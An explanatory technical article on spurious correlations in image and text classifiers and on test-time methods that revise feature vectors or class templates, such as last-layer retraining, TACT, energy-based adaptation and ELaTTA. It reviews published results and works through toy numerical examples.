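# Test-time feature adaptation under spurious correlations and what counts as genuine adaptation

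## Spurious correlations, feature vectors and test-time adaptation

A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a label that holds in a model's training data but not in general. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) describes a public collection of chest X-rays in which most of the pictures labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A neural network trained on those pictures can score well by detecting the tube, but it may then miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

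Engineers can address the problem before deployment by collecting different data or training the model differently. They can also intervene after a new input arrives but before the model answers, which is called test-time adaptation. One version, feature refinement, revises the list of numbers the network has computed from the input. Whether this can help depends on what information those numbers contain.

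### The feature extractor and the head

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a score for each class. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce its average error on labelled pictures. This ordinary form of training is called empirical risk minimisation.

Izmailov and colleagues write the finished network as m = h ∘ e. The feature extractor e is the long stack of layers that turns an input x into a feature vector z = e(x), typically hundreds or thousands of numbers. The head h is the last layer, which turns the feature vector into class scores. It is usually linear: it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. With two classes a single score is enough,

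s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b,

where b is a constant, and the sign of s decides the class. All the hard perceptual work happens in e. The head only settles how much each number counts.

### Waterbirds and its four groups

The standard test dataset for this problem is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built from two older datasets for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Each image is labeled waterbird or landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The bird is the core feature because its relation to the label never changes, and the background is the misleading cue.

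A group is one combination of label and cue, so Waterbirds has four. The table below gives their sizes alongside a toy version of the problem that later sections reuse. In the toy version, the feature vector has two numbers, (core, spurious). The core number is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the spurious number is 1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. The head has weights (1, 1.5) and no added constant, and a positive score means "waterbird".

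| Group | Training images | Feature vector | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | (1, 1) | 2.5 | right |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | (1, −1) | −0.5 | wrong |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | (−1, −1) | −2.5 | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | (−1, 1) | 0.5 | wrong |

(The four counts come from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, who list them against the groups in reverse order. Sagawa and colleagues report 56 waterbirds on land, and their 95% rule fixes the rest.)

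The toy head gives the background more weight than the bird, even though the bird alone would classify every training picture correctly. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, explain this kind of behaviour by separating a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment they trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both hinted at the label. When the two shapes were equally predictive, the network relied on the larger one more than a statistically optimal classifier would. When one shape was larger by a factor of four, the network still over-relied on it even where it was less predictive than the other. Backgrounds may have the same advantage, since they usually cover more pixels than birds do.

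Average accuracy can hide a model's failures on small groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family, in the ordinary way and measured 97.3% average accuracy on test images but only 60.0% on the worst group. Their average weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so a model that got every one of them wrong would lose only about one percentage point of average accuracy. The field therefore reports worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy a model reaches on any group.

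### What changes between training and test

In the Waterbirds training set, a water background raises the probability of a waterbird from 23% to 85%. In the test set, the background doesn't change the probability, because half of each bird type appears over water and half over land. This kind of change between training and test data in how a cue correlates with the label is called spurious shift.

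Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, give a formal version. Split the input into two parts, x = (x_c, x_s), and let y be the label. The training data invite a spurious correlation if

p_train(x_c | y) = p_test(x_c | y), but p_train(x_s | y) ≠ p_test(x_s | y).

The part x_c holds the core features, here the appearance of the waterbirds, which is the same in both datasets. The part x_s holds the spurious features, here the scenery behind the waterbirds.

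Image corruption, such as noise, blur or fog, degrades the pictures of every class alike and leaves the pairing of birds and backgrounds unchanged. In the toy example, blur might turn (1, 1) into (0.4, 0.5), a vector unlike those the head was trained on. Under spurious shift, no new vectors appear, but (1, −1), which was rare in training, becomes common. A corruption can also become a spurious cue. Barsbey and colleagues train on Corrupted CIFAR-10, in which each class of object tends to come with its own type of corruption, and the difficulty comes from that pairing rather than from the corruption itself.

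A change in class frequencies is a different kind of shift. If the test set held three times as many waterbirds, with 95% of them still over water, the background would remain a useful cue and only the prior odds of seeing a waterbird would change.

The literature's names for these changes are a trap. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, a survey of more than 400 papers, list four types of shift:

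- covariate shift: p(x) changes and p(y | x) does not
- label shift: p(y) changes and p(x | y) does not
- conditional shift: p(x | y) changes and p(y) does not
- concept shift: p(y | x) changes and p(x) does not

They put "subpopulation" problems under conditional shift, while Barsbey and colleagues use "subpopulation shift" for a change in class frequencies. The categories also overlap. A waterbird pasted onto a forest is a waterbird in both datasets, so p(y | x) for the whole picture has not changed, and Waterbirds fits the definition of covariate shift just as blurred photographs do. According to Xiao and Snoek, the large majority of test-time adaptation methods target covariate shift. When a method is claimed to be robust to covariate shift, readers can therefore tell whether it was tested on a broken cue only by checking the test data.

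### Retraining only the head

In much of the earlier work on spurious correlations, researchers blamed the feature vector. If a network failed on waterbirds over land, they reasoned that it had not learned to represent waterbirds properly and that the whole network needed a different kind of training. For example, Sagawa and colleagues' own remedy, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), trains the whole network to minimise the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. It requires a group label for every training picture.

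In 2022 Kirichenko and colleagues tested this diagnosis and found it largely mistaken. They trained a ResNet-50 in the standard way on their own version of Waterbirds, and it reached 73.8% worst-group accuracy on the usual test images. When they showed the same network test birds on a plain grey background, its worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The gap was wider for a network whose training set contained no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water, which scored 38.4% on the usual test images and 94% on the grey ones. The networks had learned to recognise the birds, but their heads gave too much weight to the backgrounds.

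If the weights in the head are the problem, replacing the head should be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the feature extractor fixed and replaced the old head with a new one fitted on a small labelled set in which all the groups are equally large. Fitting a linear head this way is logistic regression, which takes minutes even on a very large dataset. They call the method deep feature reweighting; the general term is last-layer retraining. On Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while mean accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits where the label is blond hair and the cue is gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. In the toy example, retraining might change the weights from (1, 1.5) to (1, 0.2). A waterbird on land then scores 0.8, and the model classifies all four groups correctly.

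Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the experiment and published the accuracy for each group:

| Group | Ordinary training | After head retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 96.53% | 95.07% |
| Waterbird on land | 72.86% | 92.55% |
| Landbird on land | 99.56% | 95.56% |
| Landbird on water | 86.49% | 91.33% |

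Accuracy falls slightly on the two groups where the background used to help and rises on the two where it used to hurt, with a gain of almost 20 points for waterbirds on land.

Such gains call for caution because the baseline varies. For ordinary training of a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, the papers cited so far report worst-group accuracies of 60.0%, 68.8%, 72.9% and 74.9%. Sagawa and colleagues saw it drop to 6.7% when they stopped training after a single pass through the data. A method that adds ten points to a weak baseline may therefore do no better than better-tuned ordinary training.

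Izmailov and colleagues later confirmed the central finding by comparing ordinary training with group DRO, before and after retraining the heads. Before retraining, group DRO was far ahead on Waterbirds, with 90.6% worst-group accuracy against 68.8%. After retraining, the two were about level, at 90% for group DRO and 91.1% for ordinary training. So most of group DRO's advantage came from better weighting of features that ordinary training also learns. They also found that the choice of pretraining, the earlier round of learning on a large general dataset, strongly affects the quality of the features.

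Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, looked for the mechanism by training a small network on artificial data. The core and spurious features were logical functions of separate input bits, and the spurious function was the simpler one. The network's neurons formed one subnetwork for each feature. Retraining the head on balanced data helped mainly by shrinking the weights attached to the spurious subnetwork, a pattern they also report on image datasets. The network retained the spurious feature even after it had fully learned the core one. The feature vector therefore contains information about both features, which a method that revises the vector can use.

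The separation is not always so clean. Kirichenko and colleagues tested pictures with an easy handwritten digit above a car or truck. When the digit matched the vehicle in every training picture, no new head could recover the vehicle well from the features. Le and colleagues found a less clear-cut case in photographs of skin lesions, where nearly half of the benign training images contain a coloured patch and no malignant one does. Head retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.38% to 85.84%, but lowered accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 94.29% to 77.72%. Some of the neurons that kept large weights responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. A head applies the same weights to a neuron's output for every input, so it cannot keep the first response and drop the second. Revising the feature vector for each input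 could do so, at least in principle. The evidence for these mixed neurons comes from maps of where in the image each neuron responds, which Le and colleagues warn may be inaccurate.

Core information can also be lost before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) fitted the new head to features selected from all layers. Worst-group accuracy rose from 85.99% to 88.59% on CelebA. On HAM10000, another collection of skin images, it rose from 67.31% to 69.69%, a difference no bigger than the spread between repeated runs. On Waterbirds it fell by about two points.

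The most important qualification comes from *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025), which found that retraining the head brought significant gains over ordinary training only when the held-out set was better balanced across groups than the training set. The study varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1 in both sets, with the total amount of data held constant. Some earlier studies had found that retraining helps even when the held-out data are as imbalanced as the training data. The paper traces those gains to hidden forms of rebalancing, such as giving extra weight to examples that the first model got wrong. The new head's robustness comes from labelled examples in which the cue no longer predicts the label, and a deployed system has no such examples for the inputs it is about to classify.

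### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation means changing a trained model's parameters, features or outputs using unlabelled test inputs. Researchers disagree about which of these changes count as adaptation. Xiao and Snoek distinguish test-time adaptation from related methods by when the model can use data from the new setting. In domain adaptation, unlabelled data from the new setting are available during training. In source-free domain adaptation, the model adapts to the entire test set before making predictions. In test-time adaptation, the model receives the new data only when it has to classify them.

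With no labels to learn from, the system needs some other quantity to improve. Test-time training takes it from an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective that requires no labels, such as reconstructing hidden parts of a picture. As Xiao and Snoek describe the procedure, the designer attaches a second output layer for the extra task to the shared feature extractor and trains on both losses together:

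minimise L_main(x, y; θ_e, θ_m) + L_aux(x; θ_e, θ_a).

Here θ_e are the weights of the extractor, θ_m those of the ordinary head and θ_a those of the extra output layer. For each test input, the system computes L_aux, adjusts θ_e to reduce it, and classifies the input with θ_m unchanged. Adjusting θ_e changes the input's feature vector. Feature refinement also changes the vector, but it does so directly and leaves the extractor unchanged.

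A method also has to settle what happens to its changes once it has made a prediction. In the online form they carry over. With θ₀ for the weights after training, x_t for the t-th test input, L for the unlabelled loss and η for the step size, the update is

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η∇L(x_t; θ_{t−1}).

In the episodic form the system resets after every input, so each update starts from the original weights:

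θ_t = θ₀ − η∇L(x_t; θ₀).

An episodic method given the same photograph twice will return the same answer, barring randomness. An online method may not, because the inputs it processed in between have changed the model. It can pool evidence from many inputs, which helps if they are all foggy, for instance. But it can also accumulate mistakes, and its results depend on the order of the stream. For example, a long run of waterbirds over water may have changed the model before the first waterbird on land appears. An episodic method avoids both risks but has only one image to learn from.

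Many methods do without an auxiliary task and use the model's own confidence instead. The usual measure is entropy. If the model assigns probability p_k to class k, the entropy of its prediction is

H = −Σ p_k log p_k.

The entropy of a prediction is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes and natural logarithms, the maximum is about 0.69. Tent, one of the best-known test-time methods, fine-tunes a trained model to lower the entropy of its predictions on test data. It requires no change to the original training.

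In the toy example, the standard formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts a score s to a probability. The waterbird on water has a score of 2.5, which gives a 92% probability of being a waterbird and an entropy of 0.27. The waterbird on land has a score of −0.5, which gives a probability of 38% and an entropy of 0.66, so the model misclassifies it as a landbird with low confidence. A wrong prediction can also be more confident than a correct one. If the same bird were in front of a denser forest, with a feature vector of (1, −3), the score would be −3.5 and the entropy would be 0.13, lower than for the bird that the model classified correctly.

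## How revising a feature vector corrects or causes errors

The toy head, with weights (1, 1.5), gives the waterbird on land, (1, −1), a score of −0.5 and so misclassifies it. The simplest repair is to set the misleading background feature to zero. The vector becomes (1, 0), which scores 1 and is classified correctly. The head still puts too much weight on the background, but that weight no longer affects the score.

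Real networks need not keep a cue in a coordinate of its own, so the general form of the repair removes a direction. Let e be a vector of length 1 that points along the cue. The dot product z·e measures how far z extends in that direction, and the projection formula

ẑ = z − (z·e)e

takes that part away and leaves everything at right angles to e unchanged. With e = (0, 1), it deletes the second coordinate.

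The result depends heavily on e. Suppose the system's estimate is (0.6, 0.8), which is about 37 degrees off and leans towards the bird. For the waterbird on land, z·e is −0.2, the revised vector is (1.12, −0.84) and the score is −0.14, which is still wrong. For the waterbird on water, z·e is 1.4, the revised vector is (0.16, −0.12) and the score falls from 2.5 to −0.02. A confident correct answer has become an error. The landbirds behave the same way with the signs reversed:

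| Group | Original score | After removing (0, 1) | After removing (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 2.5, right | 1, right | −0.02, wrong |
| Waterbird on land | −0.5, wrong | 1, right | −0.14, wrong |
| Landbird on land | −2.5, right | −1, right | 0.02, wrong |
| Landbird on water | 0.5, wrong | −1, right | 0.14, wrong |

The bad estimate contains some of the bird feature, so removing the estimate from the waterbird on water takes away most of that feature along with the background. It also leaves the background number slightly negative, as if the picture showed land. In this example, removal fails once the estimate leans more than about 34 degrees towards the bird. An estimate of (−0.6, 0.8), which leans as far away from the bird as the bad one leans towards it, does no damage. The waterbird on water then scores 2.38 and the one on land 0.34.

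Deleting the background component can cause errors even when the estimate of it is perfect. Suppose a waterbird on water is half hidden by reeds, so its core number is −0.2. Its original score of 1.3 gives the right answer only because of the background, so deletion lowers the score to −0.2 and makes the answer wrong. Retraining the head involves the same tradeoff, which explains the small losses in Le and colleagues' figures.

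### Estimating the direction from altered copies

One way to find e is to change an input in ways that should not affect its label and measure the direction in which its feature vector moves. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) builds a method called TACT on this idea. The paper divides the factors that shape an input into causal factors, which determine the label, and non-causal factors, which do not. Causal factors correspond to core features. Non-causal factors include more than spurious cues. For example, a microphone's gain setting is non-causal even if it was never correlated with the label.

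For each test input, TACT works as follows:

1. Make n altered copies of the input, using changes that leave the causal factors alone.
2. Run the original and the copies through the feature extractor and stack the n + 1 feature vectors as the rows of a matrix Z.
3. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the rows vary most. If every row of Z̄ is the average feature vector, these directions are the eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … of (Z − Z̄)ᵀ(Z − Z̄), ordered from most variance to least.
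4. Remove the first m of them from the original feature vector: ẑ = z − Σᵢ₌₁ᵐ (z·eᵢ)eᵢ.

Suppose three copies of the waterbird on land have different scenery and the feature vectors (1, −0.6), (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.9). Only the second number, which represents the background, varies, so the first principal component is (0, 1), the right direction to remove. Now suppose the copies are made with a colour filter that tints the plumage as well as the scenery, so that the core number moves by 0.6 whenever the background number moves by 0.8. The first principal component is then (0.6, 0.8), the direction whose removal broke all four groups.

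TACT also revises the head. Liu and colleagues treat the head's weights for class j as a prototype qⱼ, a template for that class, and the class score is the dot product z·qⱼ. They trim each prototype with the same formula, q̂ⱼ = qⱼ − Σᵢ₌₁ᵐ (qⱼ·eᵢ)eᵢ. Because the directions differ from input to input, they average the trimmed prototypes over a batch of test inputs and keep a moving average over batches. After batch i it becomes

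q̄ⱼ ← ((i − 1)/i) q̄ⱼ + (1/i) q̂ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾,

where q̂ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the average for that batch. The prediction is the class with the largest ẑ·q̄ⱼ.

For a single input, trimming the prototypes has no further effect because removing a direction twice is the same as removing it once, so ẑ·q̂ⱼ = ẑ·qⱼ. Trimming them matters only through the averaging, which brings in directions estimated from other inputs.

### When trimming is safe

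Liu and colleagues give three propositions for the case of two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. The difference between the two prototypes is a single weight vector Δq, which in the toy example is (1, 1.5). Any score then splits into a part R that trimming removes and a part K that it keeps:

z·Δq = R + K, with R = Σᵢ≤ₘ (z·eᵢ)(Δq·eᵢ) and K = Σᵢ>ₘ (z·eᵢ)(Δq·eᵢ).

The first proposition concerns inputs that the model gets wrong. Trimming corrects the error if yR < 0, yK > 0 and |R| > |K|, meaning that the removed part favours the wrong class, the kept part favours the right one, and the removed part is larger in magnitude. For the waterbird on land with e = (0, 1), R is −1.5 and K is 1, so all three conditions hold. For these inputs yK > 0 is enough, because the total can only be wrong when the kept part is right if the removed part favours the wrong class and outweighs the kept part.

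The second condition is that enough core information survives. It assumes an ideal weight vector Δp that uses only causal features and always classifies correctly. Let R* and K* be the removed and kept parts of the score under Δp. Δp still classifies the trimmed vector correctly if yK* > 0. This holds when yR* is zero or negative, or when it is positive but smaller than the whole score y(R* + K*).

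The third proposition covers inputs that the model already classifies correctly. They stay correct if the removed part did not help, meaning yR ≤ 0. If it did help, they stay correct provided the second proposition's condition holds and K has the same sign as K*, so that the learned head and the ideal head classify the remaining part the same way.

The waterbird on water shows why that last proviso is needed. With the bad estimate (0.6, 0.8), the ideal weights (1, 0) give R* = 0.84 and K* = 0.16, so enough bird information remains for an ideal head to classify the image as a waterbird. The learned head has R = 2.52 and K = −0.02, so it misclassifies the image.

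No system can check these conditions while it runs, because they involve the true label and an ideal head that nobody has. Liu and colleagues also leave the head's constant term out of the conditions for simplicity. This can matter because projection sets the component along e to zero, which is not always a neutral value. If the background number in the toy example ran from 3 for land to 5 for water, the head would need a constant of −6 to give the same scores as before. Setting the background number to zero would leave the −6 in place, and the model would call every bird a landbird.

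### How well trimming worked

Liu and colleagues tested TACT on five datasets of sound, images and text. Only one, CivilComments, involves a spurious correlation as such. The task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and in the training data toxicity is correlated with mentions of certain demographic groups. To make the altered copies, Liu and colleagues added short sentences mentioning such groups to the start or end of each comment. For birdsong, they changed the colours of the spectrograms, the pictures of sound that the network receives, to imitate different microphone settings. For tumour slides, they varied the stain colours. For the two ImageNet datasets, where they did not know the source of the shift, they used general-purpose image alterations.

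TACT was compared with three other methods that avoid gradient updates. T3A adjusts class prototypes using confident test inputs, LAME adjusts the output probabilities, and FOA learns an extra input that brings test features closer to training statistics. TACT-adapt, a variant that updates the network's weights using TACT's predictions as provisional labels, was compared with seven gradient-based methods, including Tent.

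| Dataset and shift | No adaptation | Best gradient-free rival | TACT | Best gradient-based rival | TACT-adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birdcalls: recording conditions and bird populations | 22.74 | 26.95 | 31.14 | 27.35 | 31.25 |
| Camelyon17: tumour slides from other sources | 62.31 | 69.96 | 70.17 | 83.01 | 83.70 |
| CivilComments: demographic mentions | 55.38 | 56.43 | 71.80 | 56.56 | 71.98 |
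| ImageNet-R: paintings and other renditions | 41.83 | 41.78 | 43.59 | 48.79 | 48.81 |
| ImageNet-V2: newly collected photographs | 62.97 | 63.00 | 63.33 | 63.32 | 63.44 |

(The Birdcalls figures are macro F1, a score that counts each species equally. The CivilComments figures are worst-group accuracy, and the rest are ordinary accuracy, all in per cent.)

TACT's largest gain by far is 16 points on CivilComments, the benchmark with the spurious correlation. Tent left worst-group accuracy there unchanged at 55.38%, and SHOT, which trains on the model's own confident predictions, reduced it to 13.93%. On Camelyon17, TACT's lead over T3A is well within the variation between repeated runs.

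Two features of the experiment make the absolute numbers look better than they should. First, the added sentences gave TACT prior knowledge of which cue was spurious, information that T3A and LAME do not use. Liu and colleagues accept that the method needs this knowledge. Second, they chose every method's settings by what they call oracle selection, using test labels to keep whichever settings performed best. Those labels would not be available in deployment. TACT's settings include m, the number of directions to remove, and removing too many destroys core information.

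Liu and colleagues also claim that TACT works immediately, without gradual updates. DeYO, a competing gradient-based method, trains on predictions that seem to rest on causal features, so its early answers may still depend on the cue. An ablation that switched off parts of TACT provides a check on the claim. Trimming only the feature vector, without averaging prototypes, requires no other test inputs. This raised the CivilComments score from 55.38% to 67.84%, about three quarters of the full gain. On Birdcalls it raised the score from 22.74 to 25.91, compared with 31.14 for the full method. This was less than half of the gain, so averaging over inputs mattered more there. A single step may still require a lot of computation, because every copy has to go through the feature extractor, and Liu and colleagues found that 128 or more copies were enough but small numbers often failed.

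### Revising in small steps

Instead of removing a direction in one go, a system can choose some quantity E that depends on the feature vector and lower it step by step. The general update is

z(t+1) = z(t) − η∇E(z(t)),

where z(0) is the original feature vector, η is again the step size and ∇E is the gradient, the direction in which E rises fastest.

In the toy example, let E be half the square of the spurious number. The gradient is then the spurious number itself, so with η = 0.2 each step shrinks that number by 20%. For the waterbird on land, the spurious number goes from −1 to −0.8 to −0.64, and the score rises from −0.5 to −0.2 to 0.04, so the second step corrects the error. For the waterbird on water, the score falls from 2.5 to 2.2 to 1.96, and the prediction stays correct.

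The bird in front of a denser forest, with the feature vector (1, −3), needs seven steps to be classified correctly, and its score is still −1.88 after two. A fixed number of steps therefore corrects inputs with a weak cue but leaves those with a strong cue misclassified, unless the number is large enough for all of them.

Using this E requires knowing which coordinate is spurious. The methods below lack that information, so each lowers a different quantity that it can compute without a label.

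### Moving features towards the training data

*Energy-Based Test Sample Adaptation for Domain Generalization*, by Xiao, Zhen and colleagues (2023), is an early example. It uses a small neural network, E, that takes a feature vector z and returns one number, the vector's energy. Low energy means that the vector resembles those from the training data. The probability of z is proportional to exp(−E(z)).

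They train on several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and give each one its own energy function and classifier. To train the function for photographs, they take features from cartoons and sketches, move them towards the photographs by the same procedure they will use at test time, and use the results as examples that should have higher energy than real photographs. At test time they apply Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise:

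z(t+1) = z(t) − (λ/2)∇E(z(t)) + ε, where ε is random noise with variance λ.

On its own, this procedure could change the features of a painted dog into those of a typical photograph of a house. To prevent this, Xiao and colleagues infer a summary of the input's class from its original features and give it to E as an extra input, which stays fixed during adaptation. They adapt each test input towards each training domain separately and average the predictions.

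Xiao and colleagues tested changes of style or source. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in which the model trains on three styles and is tested on the fourth, a ResNet-18 scored 83.33% with no revision steps, 84.25% with 10, 84.92% with 20 and 85.10% with 50. Accuracy also rose with more steps, by smaller and smaller amounts, for four other combinations of dataset and network in image classification and one in detecting rumours in tweets. The zero-step figure comes from the same trained model with the same averaging over domains, so the steps account for the improvement. Xiao and colleagues settled on 20 steps to save computing time.

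This method could make errors worse when a spurious cue fails at test time, because it makes test features resemble training features, which contain the spurious correlation. If the four Waterbirds groups are equally wide clouds around their toy vectors, a waterbird on land at (1, −1) is equally far from the clouds of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. But the landbird cloud holds 3.3 times as many training images, so it pulls 3.3 times as hard. The first step would weaken the bird feature more than the background feature, and the score would fall further below zero. The fixed class summary might prevent this, but the network has to infer it from the same features that led the head to the wrong class.

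### Checking features against the picture

*Test-time Adaptation for Foundation Medical Segmentation Model without Parametric Updates* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) revises the features of MedSAM, a model that outlines organs and lesions in medical images. A doctor draws a box around the region of interest, a large encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, and a small decoder turns the grid into an outline. The encoder accounts for 98.5% of the computation. Because the decoder gets its information about the image only from the grid, the method can revise the grid and rerun the decoder without changing or rerunning the encoder.

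Their E has two terms. One compares pairs of positions inside the box. If two patches of the image look different but their feature vectors are similar, the penalty is high:

½ · D(patch i, patch j) · exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖),

where D measures how much the pixel values of the two patches differ. Lowering this term restores distinctions that are visible in the image but weak in the features. The second term is the entropy of the prediction over pixels that the model already assigns to the region with at least 95% probability.

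The tests covered differences in appearance between hospitals and boxes that were too loose or too tight. Chen and colleagues measured success by the Dice coefficient, which is 100% when the predicted and true outlines cover the same area. With loose boxes, it rose from 79.81% to 86.10% for the optic disc in photographs of the retina. For grey matter in the spinal cord, it rose from 56.94% to 59.49%. In a separate test of the two terms, again on the optic disc with loose boxes, nearly all of the benefit came from the image comparison, which checks the features against the picture. It alone raised the score from 85.95% to 89.88%, while entropy alone raised it to 86.01%.

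The update formula allows any number of steps, but the reported results use one. Chen and colleagues show several steps only in an illustration, where the step size is smaller and the outline improves gradually. Their results support revising features but provide little evidence about whether repeating the revision helps.

### Searching for a confident answer

A third choice of E is the entropy of the head's own prediction. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search*, lower it without computing any gradients, so that the method can run on small devices. They call it ELaTTA. Before deployment they take the features of a few training images (20 suffice even for ImageNet) and find the k directions along which these vary most. At test time the revised vector is

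z + Vp,

where the columns of V are the k directions and p is a list of k numbers to choose. A search algorithm called CMA-ES draws a group of random candidates for p, ranks them by the entropy of the resulting prediction, moves and reshapes its sampling distribution towards the better ones, and repeats. ELaTTA returns the prediction of the lowest-entropy candidate found in any round. The feature extractor runs only once, and the head, which is cheap, runs once per candidate.

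With two classes and a linear head, a gradient step to reduce entropy can never change the answer, because it moves every score further from zero on the side where it started. A random search can change the answer if it samples candidates on both sides of the decision boundary. However, it can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one, since entropy is low on both sides.

Luo and colleagues ran tests on corrupted images, several ImageNet variants and speech with background noise. None of these is a test of spurious shift. Accuracy rose from 55.03% to 57.82% on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, and from 49.65% to 57.15% on the noisiest speech.

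The analysis applies better to corruption than to a misleading cue. It assumes that each test vector equals a clean vector plus some damage, and proves that the search can undo only the damage that lies along the k chosen directions. An image of a waterbird in a forest has no damage to undo. The directions would also be a problem, because bird and background nearly always change together in the Waterbirds training set. The main direction of variation therefore runs from "landbird on land" to "waterbird on water", and moving along it changes both bird and background.

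### Steering the class templates

*Test-Time Spectrum-Aware Latent Steering for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Dafnis and Metaxas, 2025) uses CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared space. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its feature vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a dog", one for each class. These text vectors act as the head, and spectrum-aware steering shifts them but not the image features. It is therefore not feature refinement in the strict sense, although Dafnis and Metaxas say the technique could also apply to image features, and changing the text vectors can have the same effect as changing the image features.

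The method finds the main directions of variation among the text vectors, builds a shift from them, and adds the same shift to every class's vector. It makes 63 cropped or flipped copies of the picture, keeps the 10% of views whose predictions have the lowest entropy, and averages those predictions. E is the entropy of that average plus a penalty on the size of the shift. The shift starts at zero, is updated with one gradient step on E, and is reset for the next picture.

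Adding the same vector to every class template raises all the class scores equally, which by itself would not change the predicted class. The steering works only because the method then rescales each template to length 1, which affects some classes more than others.

On four variants of ImageNet, average accuracy rose from 57.2% to 62.64%. Most of that gain came from ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because models fail on them, where accuracy rose from 47.87% to 61.23%. On ten specialised datasets, the average rose only from 63.58% to 63.86%, and accuracy on satellite images fell from 42.01% to 38.26%. The method also averages its final answer over the selected views, so some of these gains may come from using several crops rather than from the shift. Dafnis and Metaxas also tested corrupted images, but not changes in spurious correlations. They fixed the number of steps at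 one and warn that a straight-line shift may not be enough for complex changes between training and test data.

### When many steps can do what one cannot

In the toy example, one larger step could have replaced the repeated steps. Shrinking the spurious number by 20% twice multiplies it by 0.64, as does shrinking it by 36% once. More generally, if the directions to shrink are fixed in advance and each step shrinks them by a set proportion, one step of the right size along each direction gives the same result as several smaller ones.

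The right direction may depend on where the feature vector currently is. Suppose the network represents the background with two numbers, b and b², and the bird in front of the dense forest has b = −3, so its vector is (1, −3, 9). Making the forest a little thinner moves the vector in the direction (0, 1, −6). A straight path in that direction never reaches (1, 0, 0), the vector with no background, because the third number is −9 when the second reaches 0. A method that takes short steps and estimates the direction again after each one can follow the curve to (1, 0, 0). Removing two fixed directions at once would also work here, although in a real network each extra direction removed may also remove core information.

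A nonlinear head creates a similar need if E depends on the head's output. The gradient at the starting point then describes the head only near that point, and a long step may reach a point where the slope is quite different. MedSAM's decoder is nonlinear, and the slope of a neural energy function changes even when the head is linear.

Of the methods described here, only energy-based adaptation recomputes its gradient over many steps in its reported results. Increasing the steps from 10 to 50 improved results on PACS by 0.85 points with a ResNet-18 and 1.07 with a ResNet-50. Those gains could come from a better path or from moving the feature vector farther. Xiao and colleagues did not determine which, and they leave one-step versions of their method to future work.

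### When more steps overshoot

A single step can overshoot if the step size is too large. With η = 1.8 in the toy example, each update multiplies the spurious number by −0.8. A landbird on land goes from (−1, −1) to (−1, 0.8), and its score goes from −2.5 to 0.2, which turns a correct answer into an error. The next step brings the score back to −1.96.

With small steps, the danger is that E is slightly wrong. If each step shrinks the component along the earlier bad estimate, (0.6, 0.8), by 20%, the waterbird on water stays correctly classified for 21 steps and becomes an error at the 22nd. The waterbird on land improves at every step but levels off at −0.14, so it is never classified correctly. E falls throughout. Stopping early would have prevented the error on the first bird but would not have corrected the second.

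ELaTTA shows the same kind of turn on real data. Luo and colleagues varied the number of search directions and the number of rounds on ImageNet-C, where the unadapted model scores 55.03%:

| Directions | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 8 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 55.07% | 55.39% | 51.40% | 50.01% |
| 16 | 55.12% | 56.88% | 57.82% | 52.44% |
| 32 | 55.16% | 55.56% | 57.22% | 53.24% |

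With 16 directions, going from eight rounds to ten lowers accuracy by more than five points and leaves the model worse than with no adaptation. Luo and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the unsupervised objective. Because ELaTTA keeps the lowest-entropy candidate it has found, extra rounds can only lower E, so entropy can't be used to detect when accuracy starts to fall. The main results use 16 directions and eight rounds, the best of these twelve settings on the same benchmark. A user with different data would have to find the turning point again, with a margin for error of two rounds.

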